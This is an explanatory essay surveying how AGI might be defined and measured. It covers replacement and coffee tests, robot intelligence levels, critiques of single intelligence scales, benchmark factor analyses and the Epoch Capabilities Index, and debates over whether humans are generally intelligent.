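The porter and the robot each succeed in three cases out of four, but neither can replace the other. In a single-storey hospital, the lift would not matter, so the robot could replace the porter, though the porter still could not replace the robot.

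This standard is very strict, because a robot that made a million deliveries but failed at one the porter would have managed could not replace the porter. Testers could never confirm that a robot met the standard, since Sifakis accepts that testing can disprove a claim about all cases but cannot prove it. People are also inconsistent, so the porter might make a delivery one day and fail at the same one the next. In practice, a hospital would have to compare success rates and give more weight to the most harmful failures.

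Sifakis presents the replacement test as a generalization of the Turing test. In the Turing test, the task is conversation and the interrogator decides what counts as success. A machine has to seem human to pass, whereas the hospital's robot can be obviously mechanical as long as it delivers the samples. The replacement test also lets testers state the standard of success in advance, although Sifakis concedes that this may be difficult for tasks such as teaching or writing.

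A system can pass the test at one task without being intelligent. A thermostat, for example, can replace a person who keeps adjusting the heating. Sifakis says the test can compare any systems, "intelligent or not". It measures intelligence only when the task requires intelligence in people, and a test of general intelligence would need a set of such tasks.

Machines that can each replace one person well may still cause problems when they replace everyone. One very cautious self-driving car might be a good substitute for one driver, but a city full of them could block every junction. Sifakis would therefore also test vehicles in groups and require that they avoid congestion.

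### Why definitions leave out physical skill

The porter's physical work would not count under most recent definitions of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues do not test movement or touch, and the US Senate bill refers only to "cognitive tasks", as do Genewein and colleagues. The OECD's indicators are an exception because they include two robotics scales.

People who define AGI by mental ability alone have good reason to ignore a robot's strength, but physical skill involves more than strength. *Physical AI* describes a system that can correctly explain how to pick up a glass but cannot estimate its weight, grip it securely, notice that it is beginning to slip or adjust the force. Some of these failures could come from poor hardware, but others would be failures of perception and judgement, which the same definitions count when the task is a puzzle on a screen.

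Critics argue that a definition of general intelligence that leaves out physical skill is not fully general. Sifakis objects that a conversation game cannot capture people's ability to move and behave socially. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey*, call robotics essential to achieving general intelligence, because a robot can test its predictions by acting and learn from the results.

### Moravec's paradox and the coffee test

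In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. He attributed this contrast, now called Moravec's paradox, to evolution having refined the senses and movement for far longer than abstract reasoning. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) gives rough figures of hundreds of millions of years for abilities such as vision, and hundreds of thousands for the mental abilities specific to humans.

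Evolution may explain why these skills are effortless for people, but it does not fully explain why they are hard for machines. Another likely reason is that physical skills are harder for machines to practice. A chess program can play itself millions of times and start each game from a fresh board, but *Physical AI* points out that a physical system usually has no easy way to reset after a mistake such as spilling a chemical or breaking a part.

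If practice is the main obstacle, better simulators and other sources of training data should help. *Physical AI* cites a vision model that worked on real robots after training in varied simulated scenes. It also cites RT-2, a robot model that coped better with new situations because it was trained on images and text as well as robot demonstrations. So the paradox describes a difficulty that engineers can reduce rather than a permanent limit on machines.

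The coffee test, usually credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, measures this kind of everyday skill. The robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, so programmers cannot specify every movement in advance.

The test's main weakness is that it consists of a single chore. A company could train a robot in ten thousand kitchens and pass the test even if the robot could not make toast. Testers could prevent this by choosing a chore at random from a long list and not announcing it beforehand.

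### Levels of robot intelligence

Long and colleagues grade robots from IR-L0 to IR-L4 by autonomy, task difficulty, ability to cope with different surroundings, and social understanding. The table leaves out task difficulty and adds their examples.

| Level | Autonomy | Surroundings | Social understanding | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-L0 | Controlled by people | Controlled | None | Industrial welding |
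| IR-L1 | Supervised | Predictable | Basic recognition | Cleaning or reception robot |
| IR-L2 | Assisted | Some changes | Simple interaction | Bringing water on request while avoiding obstacles |
| IR-L3 | Conditional | Complex and changing | Emotional intelligence | Noticing an elderly person's distress and offering comfort or calling for help |
| IR-L4 | Full | Any | Advanced | Open-ended work without human help |

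These levels are defined as if the abilities improve together, but they may not. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen but could not tell whether its owner was upset would be above IR-L2 for coping with its surroundings but not for social understanding. Separate ratings would describe it better than a single level, as they do for GPT-5's uneven mental abilities.

Long and colleagues also list AGI among the likely technical requirements for IR-L4, their level for the most advanced robots. This suggests that a system could have AGI without being such a robot.

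According to Ning and Ding, 1X Technologies began shipping NEO, which it markets as the first humanoid robot ready for consumers' homes, in January 2026. They also cite an International Federation of Robotics figure that service robot installations grew by 30 percent in 2025, with health care and homes among the fastest-growing areas. Sales and installations are weak evidence of ability. Better evidence would be how often a robot completes ordinary chores, without remote help, in homes it has never seen. According to *Physical AI*, it was still unresolved in October 2026 whether what models learn from text, images and video lets them act reliably when objects and surroundings change.

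### Whether intelligence needs a particular body

Pothos and Widdows agree that nobody can understand human intelligence without considering the body. They include embodiment among the ingredients of people's most distinctive achievements, such as symphonies and scientific theories. But they argue that intelligence in general should not depend on a particular kind of body, and that a system with a different body, or none, could be intelligent in its own way. They care about how complex a task is, regardless of whether it involves a pen or a knife.

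Someone paralysed from the neck down could not pass the coffee test, but nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. They could probably talk a helper through making the coffee and suggest what to do if something went wrong, which takes much of the same understanding.

Physical action does not require a humanlike body either. *Physical AI* describes an AI controller that shaped the superheated plasma in an experimental fusion machine by adjusting its magnets. It also includes traffic systems that measure the flow of vehicles, change the signals and respond to the results. A definition that required hands and legs would exclude both, whatever their other abilities. Long and colleagues come close to such a requirement when they list a "highly biomimetic" structure, one that closely imitates living things, among the likely hardware for IR-L4.

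The argument against requiring a particular body is convincing, but it does not justify ignoring physical judgement. Sifakis's test suggests a way to measure that judgement separately from the quality of the limbs. Testers could have an AI system use a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, then have a person attempt the same task by controlling the robot remotely, using its cameras and arms. The robot and the kitchen would both be part of the test's context. If only the person succeeded, weak motors would not explain the AI system's failure. If both failed, the robot might need better hands. The person would need time to practise with the controls, and both would need the same information, since grip-force readings would give the AI system an advantage over a person who could only watch the cup.

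## The case against any single scale of intelligence

Some philosophers and scientists think that no scale could rank every intelligent system, however carefully its designers chose the tests. In their view, a person, an octopus and a language model have different mixes of abilities, and the question of which is most intelligent overall has no answer.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) oppose what they call the linear model, which places all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. Narrow AI is below people on this line, AGI is about level with them, and superintelligence is far above. Predictions of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines ever faster, also rely on this model, since intelligence can't grow exponentially unless it is a quantity.

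Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. Legg and Hutter's informal definition is similar, but they also add up results across environments to get a single score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any such score depends on arbitrary choices, because there is no correct way to sort all possible goals and environments into types or to decide how much each type counts. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another formula that is about as plausible will give a very different number.

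This matters more for AI than for people, because AI systems combine abilities in unfamiliar ways. They can be superhuman in one area and worse than most people in another. Even within one area, they may show great insight and then make a mistake few people would. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this "strange intelligence", as opposed to the "familiar intelligence" of a typical human. The terms describe how similar a system is to people, not how able it is. A dog's intelligence, for example, is more familiar than an octopus's. A system can also be familiar in its behavior but strange in how it produces that behavior.

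They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls such uneven machines "savant systems". She warns that people who expect AI to act like a normal human before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard, because it may never go through a humanlike stage.

Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that no person notices, yet an image-labeling program gives it a ridiculous label. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and others found that the programs were responding consistently to features that people cannot see, although critics had taken these errors as proof that the programs understood nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. They urge caution in interpreting both such odd failures and high scores on tests designed for people, such as IQ tests.

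This is good advice about a single failure or score, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim no more than that. A system that failed at most unfamiliar tasks would be less general by their definition. A blind spot can also be dangerous even if it is weak evidence about intelligence, as when a self-driving car misreads one kind of road sign.

### How weights decide a ranking

Suppose testers score two systems out of 100 on three abilities.

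| System | Reasoning | Memory | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 65 |

With equal weights, B wins by 65 to 60. If reasoning counts for 60 percent and the other two for 20 percent each, A wins by 72 to 63. In general, A is ahead whenever

$$30\,w_{\text{reasoning}} > 40\,w_{\text{memory}} + 5\,w_{\text{vision}}$$

where each $w$ is a weight. Nothing about A or B determines which weights are right.

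Real rankings have the same problem. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the same score, 53, on version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index. But on a test of reasoning about long professional documents, Astra fully completed 33.2 percent of the tasks and Fable 5.1 completed 26.2 percent (Artificial Analysis, 2026). An index that gave this kind of reasoning enough weight would put Astra ahead.

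However, the choice of weights does not always affect the ranking. A third system that scored 95, 75 and 70 would beat both A and B under any weights. The argument therefore shows only that some pairs of systems have no definite order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept something like this limit when they say that chess programs are narrower than people by "almost any plausible metric".

The weights matter less often when abilities are more closely correlated. If ten abilities were unrelated, the chance of one of two systems beating the other on all ten would be $2 \times 0.5^{10}$, or about 0.2 percent. If the abilities were almost perfectly correlated, one system would usually win on nearly all of them, and most reasonable weights would rank the two systems in the same order.

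### Realism and pluralism

In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) trace many disagreements about AI to two conceptions of intelligence that researchers seldom state. Intelligence realists hold that one universal process underlies all intelligence, that science can discover this process, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. Intelligence pluralists deny all three claims. They think there are many kinds of intelligence, each tied to a particular body and environment.

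The most important disagreement is over commensurability, the assumption that all forms of intelligence can be compared along one dimension or a few. Realists need this assumption because one form of intelligence can be the best only if the forms can be compared. Legg and Hutter's formula also depends on this assumption, since it adds together an agent's rewards from different environments.

Oldenburg and colleagues illustrate the dispute with desert ants. An ant finds its way home across featureless sand by keeping track of the distance and direction it has travelled. In a forest, where obstacles block the way, this method would work badly and landmarks would work better. Pluralists conclude that no method of navigation is best everywhere. Realists reply that ants and people solve the same problem, finding a good path under uncertainty, in different ways. Pluralists answer that "path planning"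 is a description that human observers impose, and that an ant in a desert and a person in a forest face different problems.

Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with pluralism. If every strategy that works in its own environment counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest pluralists could compare other properties instead, such as a system's efficiency or its danger to other agents.

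The strict form of pluralism also seems too strong. When a person and an AI system take the same exam, their results can be compared as exam results even if they reached their answers differently. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's position is easier to defend because it allows comparisons on particular tasks and rejects only a single overall total.

A researcher can also combine the two conceptions, for example by believing in a universal process but testing abilities separately because no good universal test exists.

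When a model fails at planning or common sense, realists tend to see a missing part that engineers can add, while pluralists tend to see a basic mismatch between machines and people. Later results can help settle particular cases. For example, the best systems now solve nearly all of the first ARC puzzles, so the early failures did not reveal a permanent limit. But this does not prove realism, since developers may have fixed many separate weaknesses one at a time.

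### Maps of natural, artificial and hybrid cognition

Some researchers want to replace a single scale with several dimensions. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) defines cognition broadly, as a graded capacity to sense, process and act on information. It places cells, animals, machines and mixtures of these on three maps, each with three axes.

| Map | Axes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
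| Without neurons, for the most part | Spatial, computational and developmental complexity | Bacteria, slime moulds, small robots built from living cells |
| Neural and artificial | Agency, interaction between agents, computational complexity | Ant colonies, humans, robot swarms |
| Humans paired with AI | Complexity of the AI, human control through feedback, depth of exchange | The chatbot ELIZA, language models, brain-computer interfaces |

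On the second map, artificial systems cluster where computational complexity is high and agency is low. By agency, Solé and colleagues mean how much a system's own choices affect its survival:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\int_0^T V\,dt\right], \qquad \mathscr{A} = \left|\frac{\partial J}{\partial \pi}\right|$$

Here $V$ measures how far the system is from breaking down, $\pi$ is its way of choosing actions, and $J$ is its expected total viability up to time $T$. Agency $\mathscr{A}$ measures how strongly $J$ depends on $\pi$. A bacterium that swims away from food may starve, so its agency is fairly high. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer usually keeps running, and its owners can copy, pause or restart it.

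Large parts of all three maps are empty, but Solé and colleagues do not think the missing combinations are impossible. Evolution may never have tried them, or engineers may not yet know how to build them. Hybrids could fill some of the gaps. In one experiment, a group of insects accepted robots as members, and a minority of robots could change the whole group's decisions.

The maps are better for suggesting new combinations than for measuring existing ones. Solé and colleagues do not calculate agency for any of the systems, and they place the systems only relative to one another, so distances on the maps have no meaning. They also describe one axis of the third map inconsistently, as human control through feedback in the text and as human cognitive complexity in a figure caption.

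### How closely AI benchmark scores go together

The main evidence for a single scale is that AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated the correlations between models' rankings on different benchmarks. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank on a coding test as to its rank on another mathematics test.

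Several studies have used factor analysis or related methods to estimate how many dimensions underlie AI benchmark scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Burnell and others that found three, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Most later studies, including Ilić and Gignac's, Krakauer's and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), found one dominant factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component and a much smaller second one.

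| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and others | 29 | One suite of tests | 33% of the shared variance for the largest of three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% for a general factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% for one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% for the first component, or 77% without the trend over time |
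| Epoch AI | Not stated | Drawn from 39 | About half for the first component |

These percentages depend on the method, the benchmarks and how much the models differ, so they are not estimates of one fixed quantity. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates also raises the correlations.

The largest study, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), analysed more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks and compared six possible structures for the scores. Its preferred structure has a strong general factor and a smaller, separate factor for each benchmark. Many of the models were modified copies of a few originals, so they do not provide 4,000 independent pieces of evidence.

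Hardy and colleagues' results support a rough ranking of models but not a precise one, because the order at the very top depends heavily on the scoring method. When they ranked the models by the general factor instead of the published average, about 90 percent of the top models they checked stayed in the top tenth, but only one of the original top 1 percent stayed in the top 1 percent.

Krakauer looked for specialization beneath the common factor by removing it and checking what correlations were left. Seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks were now negatively correlated, which Krakauer interprets as a trade-off between abilities. Much of this is probably arithmetic. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the common factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. What is left must then add up to about zero, which forces the average correlation to be close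 to

$$-\frac{1}{5-1} = -0.25$$

whether or not the models have any trade-offs. Krakauer's figure was −0.24. The pattern of positive and negative pairs could still mean something, but no second factor was stronger than chance would produce.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch AI index turns the common factor into a single number. It combines many benchmarks, so that it can compare an old model with a new one even if they have few tests in common. For each benchmark, a curve gives the score to expect from a model with a given index value:

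$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - d)}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's index value, $d$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. If $d$ is 160 and $a$ is 0.2, a model with an index value of 150 should score about 12 percent and a model at 174 about 94 percent.

The highest value so far is 174, for Claude Fable 5.2, according to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. The previous record was 169, for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI reported on November 17 that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. For comparison, GPT-5 is at 150.

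Small differences on the index are uncertain. Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 4.7 a value of 156.3, with a range from 153.5 to 163.9, which overlaps GPT-5's range of 147.3 to 156.3. The units are also a convention, fixed by setting one older model at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 174 does not mean that a model is 16 percent more capable than GPT-5.

The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* extends this objection by comparing the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in ability as a rise from 115 to 130. Even if the index ranks the systems correctly, the sizes of the gaps between them depend on the model's assumptions.

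This affects claims about how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. Stretching or compressing parts of the scale could make that acceleration disappear without changing the order of any two models. The finding has some independent support, though, because progress also sped up in 2024 on a measure from the research group METR that is based on how long tasks take people. The method's developers call it "just an early attempt" at joining benchmarks.

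### General ability, size and shared training

Even if one number summarizes the scores well, it may not measure one ability. Epoch AI distinguishes two possible explanations, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability controls performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything.

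Size explains part of the general factor. Hardy and colleagues found that models with ten times as many parameters (adjustable values) scored 1.05 units higher on the general factor. These models also scored 0.52 units higher on the separate factor for a test of broad knowledge, but the other five separate factors differed by no more than 0.13 in either direction. The general factor could still measure intelligence, because size could be what makes a model more intelligent. But size could also improve many separate abilities at once, by giving a model room to store more facts and methods.

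Shared training is another possible cause. Krakauer points out that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that companies train them with well-known benchmarks in mind. If two companies add more mathematics and code to their training data, their models will improve at both, even if learning one doesn't help with the other.

Epoch AI found some evidence of separate abilities in its second component, which it jokingly calls "Claudiness". Models scored high on it if they were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, but this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI considers this only a little evidence for the contingent world, since the component was barely distinguishable from noise.

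Hardy and colleagues found a possible trade-off in models set up to follow instructions in a chat. These models did much better on the factor specific to instruction following, but worse on the one specific to reasoning about long stories. The second result was less reliable, and the study compared existing models rather than changing one thing at a time. A better test would be to train copies of the same model on different abilities and measure how much each copy's other abilities improved.

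These studies compare AI models with other AI models, most of them built and trained in similar ways, so they don't show that people and machines belong on the same line. Adding chess engines, calculators and protein-structure programs to the sample would weaken the correlations, because each is excellent at one thing and useless at the rest. The evidence supports using a single number for rough comparisons of language models, which is a much narrower claim than the linear model.

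### Proposals to abandon AGI as a goal

If intelligence has no single scale, "human-level" is not a definite point that researchers could aim for. Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose abandoning the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. Other critics object more to the values built into definitions of AGI.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that, like health, it both describes and evaluates. People who call a behaviour intelligent are partly saying that it is good. Even a definition of AGI that looks purely technical therefore involves a judgement about which abilities are worth having.

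OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. Mustafa Suleyman, now Microsoft's AI chief, proposed a "Modern Turing Test" in which an AI system has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, rejects economic value as the only standard, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticize it for leaving out physical tasks without explaining why. They want people to state such choices openly, so that others can disagree, and to give more of the public a say in them, but they do not regard the choices themselves as mistakes.

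Values can influence what people choose to measure without necessarily affecting the result. Doctors measure blood pressure because they care about health, but the reading is not a matter of opinion. Similarly, GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage doesn't depend on how much anyone values memory. This defence of measurement works for separate abilities but not for a total score, which depends on how much each ability counts.

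The three also contributed to *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, which has 16 authors. It lists six "traps" that it says talk of AGI makes worse:

- People use one term for different goals and wrongly assume that they agree.
- Vague goals lead to claims that no experiment could refute.
- Researchers present social and political choices as technical ones.
- Money, fashion or luck decides which goals researchers pursue, as when they chase top benchmark scores.
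- Developers rely on a system's supposed generality to put off deciding what it is for.
- Other disciplines, and many of the people AI affects, have little influence over its goals.

The paper recommends specific, varied goals and wider participation in choosing them. It also recommends spreading computing resources more evenly among different kinds of research.

The paper argues for dropping AGI as a goal rather than improving its definitions, though it accepts that *Levels of AGI* avoids some of the traps. It gives three reasons. First, people usually adopt AGI because they want one goal for the whole field, which conflicts with having many. Second, the term has attracted so much hype that a careful definition may not help. Third, technology should aim to benefit people, and researchers who want one overarching goal should choose that.

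The last reason is the weakest. People disagree about what benefits humanity at least as much as about what AGI is, and an engineer told to "benefit people" would have even less idea of what to build. The first two are better reasons to fund many kinds of research, but they do not remove the need for definitions. Some companies will pursue AGI whatever academic researchers decide, and governments will need to know what those companies have built. A profile of separate scores, such as the one Hendrycks and colleagues published for GPT-5, can provide much of that information without anyone having to agree on a total score.

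## Whether humans are themselves generally intelligent

Hendrycks and colleagues built their definition of AGI on human abilities because they regard people as the only existing example of general intelligence. LeCun and some other researchers argue that people are specialists. If so, a machine could have human-level intelligence without having general intelligence, or vice versa.

To show that human intelligence differs from general intelligence, a critic has to name something that another system could learn but people could not. An argument that applies equally to every possible system shows only that no system is general without limit.

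### Tasks that people cannot learn

In *Human ≠ AGI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2020) imagines a company that lets a customer try its new AI. The AI cannot multiply 317 by 913 or memorize the customer's phone number. The company explains that the AI is human-level and that most people can't do these things either.

In his main argument, Yampolskiy defines an agent as general if it can learn anything another agent can learn. Narrow AI programs can already estimate a person's face from their voice, recover passwords from the sound of typing, and tell from a picture of the retina whether someone smokes. Yampolskiy holds that no unaided person could learn to do these things, and concludes that people are not general.

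These examples are weaker than they look. Doctors may be unable to recognize smokers from their retinas only because they have had little reason to practise. Yampolskiy also mentions people who have used special techniques to memorize 100,000 digits of π, a feat few would have thought possible.

Yampolskiy also suggests a more reliable method, which is to estimate whether a person could learn a task within 120 years, a generous lifespan. By 2020, machines could translate between hundreds of languages, but a person who needed two years for each language would take 200 years to learn 100. This distinguishes the two properties, at least for individuals, because a system that could learn 100 languages and everything a person can would be more general than the person.

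Yampolskiy's definition of general intelligence is far stricter than it needs to be to conclude that humans don't have it. If a person and a dolphin can each learn one thing the other can't, neither is general. Only a system that could learn everything learnable would qualify, and Yampolskiy accepts that AGI would then be the same as superintelligence. Most people who use the term AGI mean something much less capable.

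### Evolution and human specialization

Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues distinguish two reasons for calling people general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, from planning a trip to walking over rough ground. The other is that people can specialize in almost anything, such as medicine, plumbing or chess. Goldfeder and colleagues think both reasons are circular, because anyone who gives them is defining generality by what people can do and then treating people as the model of it. In their view, evolution gave people the skills they needed to survive, and people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

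Their main example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who seems brilliant only compared with other people, since ordinary computers play far better. LeCun makes the same point in the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), where he observes that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess.

People play chess badly by a computer's standards, but generality concerns how many things a system can do, not how well it does each. Chess had no role in human evolution, yet millions of people have learned to play it reasonably well, which is some evidence that human learning extends beyond the tasks it evolved for.

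Chollet gives a better example, which Yampolskiy quotes. When researchers asked people to find a route through a set of points, people did much worse at finding the longest route than the shortest. For the longest route, they even did worse than one of the simplest possible methods, which is to always go to the farthest remaining point. Reversing the goal hardly changes the problem for a computer, so people's skill at finding short routes probably depends on something more specific than a general ability to plan routes.

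One of LeCun's examples is a thought experiment from *Yann LeCun*, an older AI Podcast interview. About a million nerve fibres connect each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut the fibres from one eye soon after birth and reconnected them in a fixed random order. No information would be lost, but signals from neighbouring points in the world would arrive in distant parts of the visual cortex. LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see normally with that eye, because neurons in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbours.

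Nobody has tried this, but if LeCun is right, it is the kind of example critics need. An artificial neural network that connects every input to every unit in its first layer would learn equally well from scrambled and unscrambled images, because it assumes nothing about which pixels are neighbours. But it would usually need more examples than a network that makes such an assumption, so the brain's specialization is also an advantage in a world where neighbouring points tend to belong to the same object.

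### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem generalizes this trade-off between assumptions and flexibility. Suppose two switches control a lamp. The switches have four settings, and the lamp can be on or off in each, so there are $2^4 = 16$ ways to wire it. Someone has tried every setting except both switches on, and the lamp stayed off each time. Only two of the 16 wirings fit these results. In one, the lamp never lights, and in the other, it lights only when both switches are on. Whatever a learner predicts for the fourth setting, it will be right for one of these wirings and wrong for the other. The same is true for any other results from the first three settings, so every learner's prediction for the fourth is right for half of the 16 wirings on average.

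Most people would predict that the lamp lights when both switches are on, because nobody deliberately installs a lamp that never works. This is a good prediction in a real house. It does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem gives all 16 wirings equal weight, and in real houses some wirings are more likely than others.

LeCun extends the same kind of counting to the eye. With $n$ inputs that can each be on or off, the number of possible rules for answering yes or no is

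$$2^{2^n}$$

There are 16 possible rules for assigning a yes-or-no answer to each setting of two on-off switches. For a million nerve fibres, each either on or off, there are $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ such rules, and the visual cortex can compute only a minute fraction of them. LeCun concludes that people are "ridiculously specialized", but the same is true of any machine anyone could build. Even a computer with $10^{30}$ bits of memory has at most $2^{10^{30}}$ possible programs, so it too could compute only a minute fraction of the rules. Also, nearly all the rules are patternless lists of answers that nobody would want to compute.

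So neither the theorem nor LeCun's count can show that people are less general than some other system. Averaged uniformly over all possible problems, a person's or a chatbot's predictions about unseen cases are no better than random guessing.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the no free lunch theorem against definitions of AGI that cover every computable task. The theorem shows that no learner can beat chance on average when all tasks are weighted equally, but few definitions require that. Legg and Hutter, for instance, give simple environments more weight. Chollet points out that the tasks that matter in this universe are not a uniform sample of all possible tasks. Yampolskiy quotes work by the physicist Max Tegmark and others that helps explain why. They argue that neural networks succeed partly because the laws of physics favour simple patterns, such as those in which things mainly affect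 their neighbours.

Yampolskiy suggests that an AI could escape the theorem by choosing among many algorithms. This is doubtful, because the algorithms and the rule for choosing among them form one larger algorithm. In the lamp example, that larger algorithm would still have to predict whether the lamp is on or off, and would still be right half the time.

### Generality relative to a distribution of tasks

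If success always depends on which problems come up, a claim of generality should state which problems it covers. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes this part of the definition. Whether an agent $A$ is an AGI depends on four other things:

$$\mathrm{AGI}(A \mid \mathcal{T}, \mu, \Pi, B)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is a set of tasks, $\mu$ is the probability of each task coming up, $\Pi$ is the measure of performance, and $B$ is a budget of computing power, memory, data, time and tool use. Majumdar sets nine conditions for AGI, including learning new tasks, combining skills and judging one's own chance of success. The simplest condition is breadth:

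$$\mathbb{P}_{\tau \sim \mu}\big(\Pi(\tau, A; B) \ge \theta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The agent must reach performance $\theta$ on a randomly drawn task $\tau$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.05, it may fail at up to 5 percent of tasks.

Majumdar's central result is that the same agent can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof compares a distribution containing only a task the agent succeeds at with one containing only a task it fails at. This is valid but unimpressive, since nobody would test generality with a single task. However, the conclusion also holds for more realistic distributions. A system that failed at 2 percent of office tasks and 80 percent of manual tasks would satisfy the breadth condition if all the tasks were office work. If half were manual, it would fail at 41 percent and fall far short of the condition.

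Majumdar's other results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Majumdar claims, for example, that an "arbitrarily small" change in the distribution of tasks can stop an agent from being an AGI, but this is true only of an agent already at the allowed failure rate. The proof adds a task at which the agent fails, and it works only if that task's share of the new distribution is larger than the allowed failure rate. If an agent fails at 1 percent of tasks and the limit is 5 percent, changing 4 percent of the distribution cannot push it over the limit.

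The proof that no agent can be robust to every disturbance contains a similar mistake. It assumes that a guarantee of robustness fails if a disturbance ever does significant harm. That is true only if the guarantee allows no exceptions, but Majumdar's own condition allows some.

Another result supposedly limits how much an agent's experience can help with new tasks. The formula actually limits the expected gap between the agent's average score on $n$ practice tasks and its average over the whole distribution:

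$$|\text{expected gap}| \le \sqrt{\frac{2I}{n}}$$

Here $I$ measures how much the trained agent depends on the particular tasks it practised. If $I$ is 2 and $n$ is 400, the expected gap is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This bound does not limit how much the practice helped. Majumdar also concludes that scores on the practice tasks are unreliable evidence when $I$ is small, but the formula implies the opposite, because a small $I$ means a small gap.

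Majumdar concludes that no program, including the agent itself, can reliably certify that an agent is an AGI. This conclusion relies on Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. The theorem covers programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's agents have limited time and memory. If the set of tasks is finite, a tester could in principle run such an agent on all of them. Testers can also settle for strong evidence instead of certainty. An agent that failed at more than 5 percent of tasks would have less than a 0.6 percent chance of passing 100 random ones ($0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$).

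The central result still matters for using humans as the reference, because "general" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which tasks count. The tasks that people do are one possible choice, and anyone who equates "human-level" with "general" has made it, often without saying so. But generality is relative to the choice of tasks for every agent, so the result does not show that people are narrower than anything else.

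### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

This disagreement became public in December 2025, when LeCun appeared on the podcast The Information Bottleneck (*EP20*, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said there that general intelligence does not exist and that people's sense of being general is "simply an illusion". He also said that people are bad at chess because they lack the memory to search through enough possible moves.

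Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some extent in the problems it learns from, but argued that brains are still "extremely general" because they are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that can run any program, and Hassabis claimed that such a system could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

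According to The Hans India's *Can AI Ever Match Humans?*, Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. LeCun answered that he mainly objected to using "general" to mean "human level".

The argument from Turing machines is the weaker part of Hassabis's reply. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any program step by step, but so can a 1980s home computer with enough added memory, and nobody considers that computer generally intelligent. Running a program is also much easier than discovering it. Goldfeder and colleagues object that people do not have unlimited time, memory or attention. A person who completed one step every second for 120 years would finish about 3.8 billion steps, which an ordinary processor can do in about a second.

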